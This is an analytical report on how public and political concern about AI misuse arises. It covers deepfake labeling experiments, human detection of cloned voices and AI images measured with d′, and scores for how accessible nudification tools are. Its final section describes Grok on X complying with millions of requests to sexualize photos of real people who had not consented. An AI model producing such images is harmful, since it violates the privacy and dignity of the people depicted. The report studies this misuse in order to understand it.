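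Fear of being deceived does not seem to explain all of the public's concern about AI fakes. In *Deepfake Privacy*, Kugler and Pace (2021) surveyed a representative sample of US adults, who considered pornographic deepfakes made without consent extremely harmful and overwhelmingly wanted criminal penalties for the makers. Labeling these videos as fictional did not change how wrong people thought they were. Respondents judged other deepfakes much less wrongful if the videos were labeled, or if they did not show the person doing something disreputable such as taking illegal drugs. In a follow-up study, people considered making and spreading deepfake pornography as harmful as spreading real intimate images without consent, and slightly more blameworthy.

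A sexual deepfake can evidently do harm even if nobody believes it. *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power* (Mahr, 2026) places the central harm in making and circulating sexual images without consent. Belief still mattered to the victims Flynn and colleagues interviewed, who were anxious about what others would think and felt that it was up to them to prove the pictures false. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) concluded that identifying such content as AI-made does not necessarily prevent the harm. For this category of misuse, the point at which images become indistinguishable from photographs is therefore the wrong threshold for a forecaster to use.

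Labels work better on fakes that make a factual claim, but they don't remove the effect completely. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. In the first two, a fictional official appeared to admit taking a bribe, and in the third a fictional vegan influencer appeared to confess to eating meat. In the second experiment, 86.5% of people who saw the deepfake without a warning judged the official guilty because of the video. A warning that this particular video was a deepfake reduced the figure to 47.1%. In a control group, where background noise covered the confession, it was 10.4%.

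The third experiment used newer AI and gave similar results. Without a warning, 87.5% of participants believed the deepfake, compared with 56.0% of those who were warned. A real recording shown without a warning was believed by a similar share, 83.3%. Across the experiments, about half of those who were warned and agreed that the video was fake still relied on it. The set-up may have encouraged this, because they were judging an invented person in an invented story and had almost no other information.

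In the first experiment of *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), 1,250 UK adults read four statements about a hit-and-run accident. Most then watched a deepfake video of a witness accusing a local politician of being the driver. A warning made viewers less inclined to think the politician guilty, but they were still more inclined to think so than the control group, which only read the statements.

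The wording of a label complicates all such experiments. According to earlier research summarised in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), people take "deepfake" and "manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead them, but take "AI generated" to describe only how the content was made. A "deepfake" warning therefore implies an intent to mislead as well as a lack of authenticity.

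The experiments also measure disapproval, not salience. Kugler and Pace published their results in November 2021, almost two years before sustained attention to private victims began. Brigham and colleagues cite a ten-country survey in which few people knew much about AI-made intimate images, but respondents thought that victims had a right to be upset. People were ready to condemn the abuse long before most of them had reason to think about it. Surveys like these can help a forecaster judge how strongly the public will react once it notices a misuse, but not when it will notice. *Behind the Deepfake* (2024), a UK survey from early June 2024, has the same limitation. In it, 90% of respondents were concerned about deepfakes, but without an earlier survey that asked the same question, nobody can tell whether concern had risen.

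### Voice cloning: access first, then an incident

Accessibility explains the start of sustained concern better than any single incident does. The company frauds of 2019 and 2020 were sudden and costly, and the 2019 case made international news, but they did not lead to the lasting concern that the focusing-event account would predict. Sustained concern began only after cloning had become easy enough for an ordinary caller to imitate an ordinary person.

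General excitement about AI after the release of ChatGPT remains a serious alternative explanation. Xian and colleagues found that news coverage of generative AI spikes around major breakthroughs and policy debates (summarised in Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, *Setting the AI Agenda*, 2024). A researcher could separate the two explanations by calculating stories about cloned voices as a share of all articles about AI, rather than of all news articles. If that share also rose in March 2023, general excitement about AI could not account for the whole increase. If it stayed flat, the case that capability drove the increase would be much weaker than the two-month lag suggests.

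The rule against unsolicited AI voice calls is easier to explain, because it fits Kingdon's three streams almost exactly. The Federal Communications Commission already had its legal interpretation, and the fake Biden call gave it a reason to act at once. Signal value helps explain why the call had such an effect. Unlike the frauds, it took no money from anybody, but it suggested that any election could be targeted in the same way.

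### Sexual images: an old tool and new victims

The simplest version of the capability account fits this case poorly. Sustained attention to private victims came 51 months after DeepNude and 13 months after Stable Diffusion, and even the shorter delay is long enough that it should count against the theory.

Comparing countries is a better way to test whether a tool or an incident moved concern, because developers release a tool to much of the world at once while an incident happens in one place. The Spanish school case and the one in New Jersey became news within weeks of each other. Unconnected scandals so close together suggest a common cause, and easy-to-use nudification apps are the obvious candidate, though American journalists may also have looked for a local case after reading about the Spanish one. South Korea's alarm came eleven months after Spain's and followed the exposure of the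 Telegram groups there, so the incident determined its timing.

South Korea also illustrates Baumgartner and Jones's point. If cases had continued at the rate of the first seven months of 2024, police would have recorded 3.3 times as many that year as in 2021. Police figures suggest that the problem grew over three years, but political attention to it rose within a month. Parliament already had its 2020 law to build on.

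Concern also depended on who the victims were. The first wave of sexual deepfakes mainly targeted celebrities, and Brigham and colleagues describe an earlier study by Fido and colleagues in which people thought deepfakes of celebrities were less harmful and less criminal, especially if the celebrity was a man. Eaton, Scott and colleagues (2025) varied the victim's race and gender in an experiment with 1,925 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Participants thought that male victims suffered less harm than female victims, and that Black women suffered less than Asian or white women, even though the method of abuse was the same. Measuring what the tool can do therefore cannot fully predict public sympathy. Celebrity does not always reduce that sympathy, as the outrage over the Taylor Swift images showed.

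The earlier abuse may have attracted little concern of its own because it had low signal value. In 2019 Representative Adam Schiff warned at a congressional hearing that deepfakes could disrupt entire election campaigns. Tech Policy Press' *Exploring Legal Approaches to Regulating Nonconsensual Deepfake Pornography* contrasts his warning with a study from that year that found about 96% of deepfake videos online were pornographic. A faked candidate seemed to threaten democracy, while the sexual humiliation of women was already a familiar harm. The school cases of 2023 showed parents that any child with a photograph online could now be a victim.

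So for sexual images, capability made the scandals possible, and the scandals largely determined when the public became concerned. Capability also affects how soon a scandal occurs, because an easier tool produces more incidents and each incident has some chance of becoming a focusing event. Suppose one incident in 200 becomes a national story. At 10 incidents a month, the average wait is 20 months. If a new app raises the number to 100 a month, the average wait falls to two months. A forecaster can then expect a scandal without knowing which school it will involve.

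### Phishing: capability without a political response

Warnings about AI-written phishing came before any well-documented misuse. No focusing event explains them, unless the release of ChatGPT counts as one. General excitement about AI could explain them, and so could signal value, because a machine that wrote fluent letters was an obvious sign that scams would become more convincing.

Politicians did much less. Language models now write phishing messages as well as human experts do, yet no AI-specific rule has followed. This case contradicts the strong form of the capability account, which holds that a large enough advance is sufficient to produce a political response. Warnings from specialists are evidently not sufficient either, because specialists can keep a risk in the newspapers without politicians taking it up. Bruinsma and colleagues analysed 74 Swedish opinion articles about AI and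 found that academics had written 31 and politicians 14.

One possible reason is that the recipient of a phishing email usually cannot discover that AI was involved and tell a reporter about it. The victim of a fake nude often can, even when the image is flawless. This matters more than whether AI leaves a visible trace, as it often does in fake videos but not in emails. In Clark and Lewandowsky's third experiment, 80% of the warned viewers who thought the deepfake was fake mentioned something about the video itself, such as a visual defect, and only 20% mentioned the warning. But visible defects cannot be essential, because concern about sexual images grew as the images became cleaner.

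Another possibility is that phishing lacks victims with whom the public can identify. Its costs fall on companies and on large numbers of scattered individuals, many of whom lose small sums. The voice frauds of 2019 and 2020 offer some support for this. Somebody did recognise those voices as fakes, but the victims were businesses, and public attention soon faded. It lasted when scammers later used cloned voices in calls to grandparents. The comparison is imperfect, since voice cloning also became much easier between the two sets of cases.

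The difference in existing law also fits Kingdon's account. Campaigners against sexual deepfakes could propose extending the laws on real photographs to fakes, a ready solution, while fraud law had no such gap to close.

Three cases are too few to show how much each of these differences contributed. Romance scams run by chatbots would be a good fourth case. They have individual victims with painful stories, fraud law already covers them, and the victim usually cannot tell whether a person or a program wrote the messages. If these scams attract sustained attention and new laws, sympathetic victims matter more than proof that AI was involved or a gap in the law. If they get as little political attention as phishing, a forecaster should be slow to predict AI-specific legislation for any misuse that is already a crime and that victims cannot trace to AI.

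## Measuring realism

In a realism test, people try to tell real items from AI-made ones, and researchers count their mistakes. Results vary widely. In one recent test with pictures of people, participants were right 54% of the time, little better than guessing, and in another they were right 85% of the time. A forecaster who had read only one of these studies would conclude either that images had already passed the realism threshold or that they still had some way to go, depending on which study it was. To use either number, a forecaster has to know what task the participants had, who they were and which pictures they saw.

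### Test designs

Most researchers use a *yes/no* test, in which participants see or hear one item at a time and answer "real" or "AI". This resembles daily life, where people seldom see a fake photograph next to an original. But the answers depend on how readily participants suspect a fake, as well as how well they can tell real items from fake ones.

In a *forced-choice* test, participants see a real item and an AI-made one together and must say which is which. General suspicion can't affect the score, because every pair contains exactly one fake. But the task is easier because participants can compare the two directly. The name causes confusion because some researchers use it for any test without an "unsure" option, even if participants judge one item at a time.

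A *same-or-different* test measures likeness to a particular person. Participants hear two recordings and say whether the same person is speaking in both. They don't need to know that AI is involved.

### Sensitivity

The share of fakes that people catch is a poor measure by itself, because someone who calls everything AI will catch them all. *Sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", corrects for this by using both kinds of correct answer:

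d′ = z(hit rate) + z(correct-rejection rate)

The hit rate is the share of AI items that participants call AI, and the correct-rejection rate is the share of real items that they call real. The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

The formula comes from signal detection theory. Suppose each item seems more or less artificial to a participant. Impressions of real items form one bell curve, impressions of AI items form another, and d′ is the distance between the two peaks. The participant answers "AI" whenever the impression passes some cut-off. A more suspicious person has a lower cut-off, so she correctly flags more AI items but also wrongly flags more real ones, and her d′ stays the same. Researchers report the cut-off separately as the *criterion*, c, which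 is zero for someone who favors neither answer.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision—language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, report results from 1,667 adults who judged portraits one at a time. They were right about 84.7% of the AI portraits and 85.7% of the real ones:

d′ = z(0.847) + z(0.857) = 1.02 + 1.07 ≈ 2.1

For unbiased participants who are right 54% of the time on both kinds of item, the result is close to zero:

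d′ = z(0.54) + z(0.54) = 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.2

Kim and colleagues also gave the portraits to 19 AI models, and one model's results show why both rates matter. Claude Opus 4.8 correctly identified 96.2% of the AI portraits, more than the human participants did, but only 31.8% of the real photographs. Its d′ works out to about 1.3, well below the human participants'.

Scores from different test designs need converting before they can be compared. In a forced-choice test, d′ is √2 times z(proportion correct), so people with a d′ of 2.1 would score about 93% if they saw the portraits in pairs, instead of 85%. Same-or-different tests need more complicated formulas, so comparing their results with those for real recordings is often simpler.

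A small test can't establish that d′ is zero. With 100 judgements of AI items and 100 of real ones, a d′ near zero has a margin of error of about ±0.35, which falls to about ±0.11 with 1,000 of each. Both margins understate the uncertainty if a few participants or a few items supply most of the judgements.

### Voices that sound human

The best evidence of change over time comes from an online listening game. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 players on speech from 138 systems and compared them with results from the same game in 2021. Accuracy on fake speech fell only slightly, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. They conclude that people have become no worse at hearing the flaws in fake speech but now distrust real recordings more.

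Players seem to have become worse at telling real speech from fake. If they had only become more suspicious, they would have caught more fakes as well as rejecting more real speech. At the 2021 level of sensitivity, players who correctly identified 64.1% of real speech would have caught about 80% of fakes, but they caught 71.2%. Sensitivity (d′) fell from about 1.2 to 0.9, and players also leaned slightly more towards answering "fake". For commercial systems, which were the hardest to detect, d′ was only about 0.65.

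The 2021 game used 13 systems and the later one used ten times as many, of many different kinds, so the fall in d′ between the two games partly depends on which systems the researchers included. Müller is affiliated with Resemble AI, a company that sells synthetic speech.

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested clones they had made with ElevenLabs. Their 300 listeners correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, for a d′ of about 0.7. Longer clips and unscripted speech were easier to judge.

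*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) used the same company's software and found a d′ of only 0.1. The researchers gave the software about four minutes of each speaker's voice and removed breaths and background noise from both the real and cloned clips. With 50 listeners, the result is compatible with a true value anywhere from zero to about 0.2. A separate group of listeners found it much easier to detect generic AI voices, which don't imitate a particular person.

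Both groups heard the same 40 human voices. Listeners called these voices human 81% of the time when the other voices were generic AI voices, but only 62% of the time when the others were clones. People evidently judge a voice partly by comparing it with the others in the test, so even the score for real speech is not a fixed baseline.

| Yes/no test of voices | Right about AI voices | Right about real voices | d′ |
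|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Choong, 2021 game | 72.9% | 72.7% | 1.2 |
| Müller and Choong, 2026 game | 71.2% | 64.1% | 0.9 |
| Müller and Choong, commercial systems only | 61.3% | 64.1% | 0.6 |
| Barrington and colleagues, clones | 60.8% | 67.4% | 0.7 |
| Lavan and colleagues, generic AI voices | 59% | 81% | 1.3 |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones | 42% | 62% | 0.1 |

Published values of d′ are worth checking against the response rates. In a follow-up experiment, Lavan and colleagues report a d′ of 2.9 for the generic voices, but the response rates they give imply a d′ of only about 0.9. Averaging over listeners could explain a small difference, but not one this large.

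In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) played the clips of cloned and real voices from Lavan's study to 172 people aged 18 to 30. These listeners first heard labelled examples and practised with feedback, and were told to wear headphones. They did better than chance. They also judged faces, but those who did well with faces did not reliably do well with voices. A forecaster therefore can't assume that a group that spots fake pictures will also spot fake calls.

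Practice doesn't always help people tell fake speech from real speech. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to fake speech but didn't make the listeners better at detecting it.

Only one of these studies used scam scripts. For *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) wrote the openings of four fraudulent calls, about a bank account, taxes, a lottery and a prize. Human speakers and AI voices read the same scripts, including each "um" and "uh", in a calm tone and an urgent one. The 22 participants had a d′ of about zero. Many of them took hesitations as a sign of a human speaker, although the AI recordings contained hesitations too.

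Bhatti and colleagues report that participants were right only 37.5% of the time, which they describe as reliably worse than guessing. But they let people answer "unsure" and counted that answer as wrong. Someone who was unsure about a quarter of the clips and guessed on the rest would score 37.5% on average, so the comparison with the 50% chance level is misleading. The d′ is more informative, though it is based on only two human speakers and two AI voices.

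### Voices that sound like a particular person

Sounding human and sounding like a particular person are separate realism thresholds, and a system can pass the first long before the second. The AI voices in the simulated scam calls were generic, which would be enough for a fraudster pretending to be a bank clerk the victim has never met. A fraudster pretending to be the victim's grandson also needs the voice to sound like him.

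*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) is the largest test of likeness. It asked 1,290 listeners whether two recordings were of the same person, and collected 124,876 judgements. The recordings were of 100 public figures, clones of them and blends of two people's voices. Listeners answered "the same person" 69% of the time when both were real recordings of one speaker, made on different occasions. The figure was 59% when the second recording was a clone of the first speaker, and 26% when it was a real recording of somebody else of the same sex and a similar age and accent.

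Clones therefore covered about three-quarters of the distance between a stranger and the speaker's own voice:

(59 − 26) ÷ (69 − 26) = 33 ÷ 43 ≈ 77%

Converting the percentages with z first gives almost the same answer, 76%. On this scale, 0% means a clone sounds no more like its target than a stranger does, and 100% means it sounds as much like the target as another real recording. The raw rejection rate makes the clones look less convincing than they are, because listeners rejected 41% of the clones but also 31% of the genuine matches.

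The clones varied widely around the average. For 26% of the clone pairs, most listeners thought they were hearing two different people. An offender who can listen to several attempts and use the best one can do better than the average.

Barrington and colleagues ran a similar test with 304 other listeners and 220 speakers. The typical listener answered "same" for 100% of the real matches, 83% of the clones and 11% of the pairs of different speakers. By the same calculation, the clones covered 81% of the distance between different speakers and real matches. That is close to the VIPBench result, although the raw percentages differ widely, probably because the recordings were different.

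Likeness also depends on the speaker. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, used three commercial services to clone the voices of speakers of standard Mandarin and speakers with heavy regional accents. Listeners thought the clones sounded less like the originals when the speaker had a heavy accent. They also found the clones easier to understand than the originals, especially those of accented speakers, which suggests the software smoothed out some of the accent. People with strong accents may therefore be harder to impersonate for a while.

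Neither of the two large tests reproduces a call to a relative. In 78% of the judgements in VIPBench, the listener could not identify the speaker, and the people in Barrington's recordings were strangers to the listeners. Earlier research that Tang and Groh cite found that people who know a voice are better at recognising that two recordings of it come from the same person. A mother might therefore notice small flaws in a clone of her son's voice that a stranger would miss. But she might also accept small differences, because she has heard him tired, ill and upset.

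### Has voice cloning passed an "indistinguishable threshold"?

Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo who studies deepfakes, wrote in *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake* (Lyu, 2025) that voice cloning had crossed what he "would call the 'indistinguishable threshold'". He said that a few seconds of audio are now enough to produce a convincing clone with natural rhythm, emotion and breathing, and that the old signs of a fake have largely disappeared. He cited no listening test for these claims.

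The research review he wrote with two colleagues, *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026), makes a weaker claim. It cites the results from Barrington and colleagues and an experiment in which listeners spotted about 73% of fakes, and concludes that people can't rely on their ears alone under realistic conditions. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) describes recent progress as a "step change" that makes it possible to mislead listeners, which is also a weaker claim than saying that nobody can tell.

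Taken literally, Lyu's statement is nearly right for short, clean sentences in strangers' voices, as in Lavan's study. It is wrong for the commercial systems in the 2026 listening game, where an unbiased listener with a d′ of 0.65 would be right about 63% of the time. The evidence indicates that clones of a particular person's voice come close to that person's likeness but fall short of real recordings.

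A forecaster should therefore not use December 2025 as the date when cloned voices became indistinguishable. If the threshold is that ordinary people cannot reliably tell cloned voices from real ones, the clones had passed it by March 2025, when Barrington and colleagues published their results. Their listeners knew that some voices were AI-made and still took about four in ten clones for real people. Cloned voices may well have passed the threshold earlier, since March 2025 is only when these results were published.

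### Why one image study finds 54% and another 85%

The lower figure comes from *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025). The higher one comes from the portraits described above, which *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) covers in more detail. Both studies used a yes/no test with 20 pictures per session.

| | Pavão | Kim and Kim |
|---|---|---|
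| AI images | Midjourney v7 | ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 |
| Selection | Several attempts per prompt, the most realistic kept | No step for choosing the best results |
| Subject | People in everyday scenes | Face portraits |
| Participants | 165, mostly from personal and professional networks | 1,664 volunteers aged 20 to 69 |
| Practice | None described | Four pictures with feedback |
| d′ | 0.2 | 2.1 |

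Differences between the participants probably don't explain the gap. Pavão thinks his participants were more familiar with AI than most people, which should have raised their scores. In the portrait study, accuracy fell from 88.5% among people in their twenties (d′ of about 2.4) to 65.9% among those in their sixties (d′ of about 0.8), but even the oldest group did better than Pavão's participants.

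Viewing conditions seem to matter less. In the portrait study, people on computers scored 3.65 percentage points higher than those on phones. Some of that difference may be due to who owns which device, and it is far smaller than the 31-point gap between the studies. The four practice pictures may have helped somewhat. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), analysts became better at telling real from AI-made images, but they had studied 57 labelled examples.

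The choice of generator has a much larger effect. Phone users in the portrait study caught 88.3% of the portraits from Imagen 3 but 79.9% of those from ChatGPT-4o. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, found a far wider range with images resembling the photographs people submit in legal disputes, such as pictures of damaged cars and spoiled food. They gave the same descriptions to six generators and used the results without picking the best. Their 136 participants caught 93.0% of the images from Qwen-Image-Plus and only 48.5% of those from Gemini 3 Pro Image.

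Tan and colleagues' participants did slightly better than guessing on the Gemini images. They called 48.5% of them synthetic, which the paper describes as indistinguishable from chance, but only 35.8% of the real photographs. The d′ is about 0.3 for Gemini and 1.8 for Qwen. Changing the generator can therefore account for most of a gap like the one between 0.2 and 2.1, even without hand-picking.

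Hand-picking must have contributed to Pavão's result too, because his images varied so much in how deceptive they were. Participants were right about the easiest image 87% of the time and about the most deceptive one 26% of the time. It is impossible to say how much of the gap comes from selection and how much from Midjourney, since he used only one generator and selected all its images. Showing the same people both selected and unselected Midjourney images could separate the two effects.

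The right result for a forecaster to use depends on the offender. Someone who needs one convincing picture can make many and keep the best. If one picture in ten passes as real, 20 attempts have an 88% chance of producing at least one that does, though the offender must also be able to recognise it. Results for unselected images are the better guide for software that makes and sends thousands of pictures without anyone looking at them.

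Older studies of faces are useful mainly as history. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment by Nightingale and Farid in which people rated synthetic faces as more trustworthy than real ones. Generators of that period could make a believable close-up of a person who did not exist, which was enough for a fake profile but not for a picture of a particular classmate in a particular scene. Images therefore also have separate thresholds for looking real and for resembling a specific person.

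### How realism tests mislead

Hand-picking items makes a technology's output look more realistic than it usually is. The practice is also common in voice research. Lavan and colleagues, for instance, regenerated any clip that contained an obvious fault.

*Alerted participants* have the opposite effect. They listen for flaws because they know that half the items are fake, but on an ordinary phone call they would be listening to what the caller wants. Barrington and colleagues warn that people in real situations may pay less attention to the voice and so be easier to fool.

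People also can't keep up the suspicion they show in a test, because real callers far outnumber cloned ones. Suppose one call in 100 uses a clone, and a listener performs as well as the average player in the 2026 listening game. She would catch 71% of the clones but also reject 36% of the genuine callers, hanging up on about 50 real people for every clone she caught. Most people would soon stop trying, so a d′ of 0.9 gives them little protection in practice.

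Clean audio can make clones seem either harder or easier to detect than they are in practice. The six recordings that Barrington's listeners unanimously judged correctly were all real and contained background noise, mouth clicks and hesitations. Removing such sounds takes away evidence that a real speaker is real, which lowers d′. But a telephone line may hide a clone's flaws, so a test with full-quality clips can make clones seem easier to detect than they are on a call.

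People probably look more perceptive in these experiments than they would be in a crisis, because they are under no emotional pressure. The scam scripts in Bhatti's study included urgent versions, but the participants were rating clips for a small payment and had nothing to lose. None of these experiments measured how much difference real fear makes, and whether a frightened target would then send money is a separate question.

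The tests may also exaggerate the danger because participants hear a fixed clip and can't reply to it. On a real call, the target can ask an unexpected question. Barrington and colleagues suggest doing so because longer and less scripted speech was easier to judge.

A realism threshold for voice-clone fraud might be a d′ below 0.5 in a yes/no test where people over 60 listen to 20-second clips of someone they know over a telephone line. The researchers would clone ordinary people's voices with the best service open to the public and use the first clip it produced for each voice. To measure a trend, they would repeat the test every year with the same procedure and the same real recordings, but with new clones and new listeners of the same kind.

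## Measuring accessibility

Realism tests measure how real a finished picture or recording seems, but not how many people could have made it. That number depends on what the maker needs, which a forecaster can track through seven quantities.

| Quantity | What to record |
|---|---|
| Money | The price of one usable output, including any equipment |
| Time | Minutes or hours from the first step to a usable output |
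| Skill | Steps that an untrained person can't complete without help |
| Source material | The number of pictures, or seconds of speech, of the victim |
| Number of tools | Working tools, counted with the same search each time |
| Ease of finding | Whether a search engine, an app store or a familiar service leads to a tool |
| Refusal | The share of plainly harmful requests that the provider turns down |

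The word "usable" matters for the first two. If a tool costs 31 cents per image and one image in ten is good enough, each usable image costs $3.10.

### Why the worst obstacle sets the pace

A user has to get past every obstacle, so an average over the seven quantities would be misleading. Suppose that, of the people willing to make a certain kind of fake, 90% can afford it, 80% have the time, 95% have a suitable photograph and 1% have the skill. If these shares are independent of one another, the proportion who can do it is:

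0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 0.7%

Making the tool free would raise this figure to about 0.8%, while an app simple enough for half of them to use would raise it to 34%. A forecaster who tracked only falling prices would miss the much larger effect of making the tool easier to use.

A rough score is enough for most purposes. An obstacle gets 0 if it stops nearly everyone willing to commit the misuse, 1 if it stops most of them, 2 if it stops some and 3 if it stops hardly anyone. Each way of committing the misuse gets the lowest score among its obstacles.

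Each way of carrying out a misuse needs its own score, because people will choose the easiest one they can find. Money can sometimes replace skill. *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2025) describes a website where a human "expert" made fake nudes for $20 each, while automatic services charged an average of 31 cents. Similarly, if nine out of ten providers refuse a request, the tenth determines the score, as long as people can find it.

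A user needs only one tool, so the number of tools is not an obstacle in this sense. It should be reported beside the score because it indicates how much access would remain if a provider closed.

All these scores are judgements. Two people should assign them separately and compare results, preferably before either of them looks at the news coverage.

### Images from 2017 to 2026

The scores below apply to making a fake sexual image of a particular person. The last column covers Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, in the first week of January 2026.

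| | 2017: face-swapping software | 2019: DeepNude | 2022: open-weight generator | 2026: nudification websites | 2026: Grok on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Time | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Skill | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Source material | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of finding | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Refusal | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 (revealing clothing) |
| **Lowest score** | **0** | **1** | **1** | **2** | **3** |
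| Tools | A few | One, soon withdrawn | A few, widely copied | At least 181 sites | One |

Lack of skill was the biggest obstacle in 2017, because few people could run the software. DeepNude removed that obstacle, but after the app was withdrawn, most people would have had to hunt for a copy. The 2022 generator was easy to obtain, but retraining it to depict a particular person took skill. Websites then did that work for users, who only had to upload a photo. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* dates this change to 2023, when a single photo and an internet connection became enough.

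The choice of accessibility threshold affects how to read the 51 months between DeepNude and sustained public attention. If the threshold is a score of 2, meaning several tools that stay available, it was crossed in 2023, the same year as the school scandals in Spain and New Jersey. The capability account then looks much better than it did with DeepNude as the starting point. But choosing the threshold after seeing when attention rose makes that improvement suspect. The rule needs a fairer test on a misuse category whose outcome nobody yet knows.

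Celebrities were once the easiest targets because there were so many pictures of them. As the tools came to need fewer source pictures, other people became easier to target. *From Celebrities to Anyone* covers 24,105 sexual fakes posted on a 4chan board over 41 days in early 2026. Of these, 55.8% showed people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. Some of that difference comes from the choice of site, because the main forum in the earlier research allowed only celebrity targets.

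### Counting the tools

Gibson and colleagues studied 20 nudification websites in July 2024. They had collected 24 from advocacy groups and articles ranking such sites, but four had already gone offline. A researcher opened each site in a fresh browser and recorded every screen, from the home page to the payment options and account deletion. A second researcher did the same for the first ten sites, and the two agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

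The lowest paid tier cost between 6 cents and $1 per image. At the average price, 1,000 images would cost $310. Four sites let people start generating images without an account. Half the sites mentioned the consent of the person in the picture, but none verified it. For ethical reasons, the researchers uploaded no photographs, so they recorded what the sites advertised and could not judge the quality of the results.

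Five of the 20 sites also sold other businesses access to their models. A count of websites can therefore overstate the number of independent tools, and closing one supplier might disable several sites at once.

The largest count comes from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies online harm. ISD's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) lists 181 websites found in March 2026, including face-swapping and general image-editing sites that lacked safeguards. Together they averaged 40.1 million unique visitors a month. Of the 163 sites accessible from the United Kingdom, two verified users' ages, 61 asked users to click a button, and 100 did neither.

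Earlier counts were much smaller. Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, found 34 providers with 24 million visitors in one month of 2023. ISD's *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* covered 31 sites with almost 21 million monthly visits in May 2025. These figures don't form a trend, because each search used different methods and included different kinds of tools. Between the first count and the last, the number of sites rose more than fivefold but visitors rose by only about two-thirds, so many of the additional sites must be small. The totals also count a person once for each site they visit, and a visit doesn't always produce an image.

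Prices have changed little since Gibson's study. ISD gives a typical range of 10 to 50 cents per generation, though it also describes $1 per image as the low end. If the audience has grown since 2024, lower prices are probably not the reason.

ISD also examined how people reached the ten most popular sites, which received 161 million visits in three months. More than half of the visits were direct, a quarter came through search engines and 16% through links on other websites. Social media accounted for 3.6%, or 5.8 million visits, most of them from mainstream platforms such as YouTube and X. Apps can also become harder to find. In March 2026, ISD's searches in Apple's and Google's app stores readily turned up nudification apps, but by June the same searches no longer did.

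Counting downloadable models measures a different supply. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) collected the public records of every model that users of one sharing site had labelled as depicting a celebrity. People uploaded 34,439 of these models between November 2022 and December 2024, and the models were downloaded 14.9 million times in total. Users applied the label loosely, since one of the "celebrities" had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. In a separate set of about 2,000 models that the researchers labelled by hand, 96% imitated women.

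Many uploaders reported training a model on as few as 20 pictures, and one tutorial promised results in 15 minutes on a consumer computer. Most users didn't need to train a model at all, because someone else had already done it. Each model had an average of 433 downloads, and a single person had uploaded 975 models. A few skilled people can therefore make the skill unnecessary for many others. The download counts don't show how many sexual images people made. Only 14.5% of the models were tagged "sexy", but uploaders had a reason to hide sexual purposes from the site.

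People without the necessary skill can also hire someone who has it on ordinary freelance marketplaces. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* identifies 593 listings for AI-made sexual content on Fiverr, 82.8% of which offered features that could produce deepfakes. About three-quarters of the sellers had joined in 2025.

### Grok, December 2025 to January 2026

Grok is a chatbot owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owned X at the time. Grok has its own account on X, so a user could reply to another person's photograph and ask Grok to edit it. The edited picture would then appear publicly in the replies.

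xAI had offered a "Spicy Mode" for adult content since August 2025, and during December more and more users asked Grok's account to undress people in photographs. The Independent dates a new image-editing feature to 29 December. Two days later Musk posted a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, an analysis for The New York Times, found that Grok's account had posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post. In the next nine days it posted more than 4.4 million, 14 times as many.

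For years, nudification websites had sold images that were more explicit than most of the sexualised pictures Grok made on X, which showed people in bikinis or underwear. But Grok was free and built into an app that people already had open, with the victim's photograph already on the screen. The websites scored 2 for both affordability and ease of finding, and Grok scored 3 for both.

In *Grok Unleashed*, a study for the European non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok's account and 20,000 images it had produced between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% of the mentions were replies, and in 97.5% of those the person addressing Grok had not written the original post. Only 6% of the images showed recognisable public figures. The software complied with plain requests, so users didn't need to trick it.

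Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexualised. One was the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning organisation that Musk had sued in 2023 over its research on X.

| | Images examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 posted on 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million in nine days |
| CCDH | Random sample of 20,000 from 29 December to 8 January | Anyone in a sexual pose, in revealing clothing or covered in fluid meant to look sexual | 65%, or 3.0 million in 11 days |
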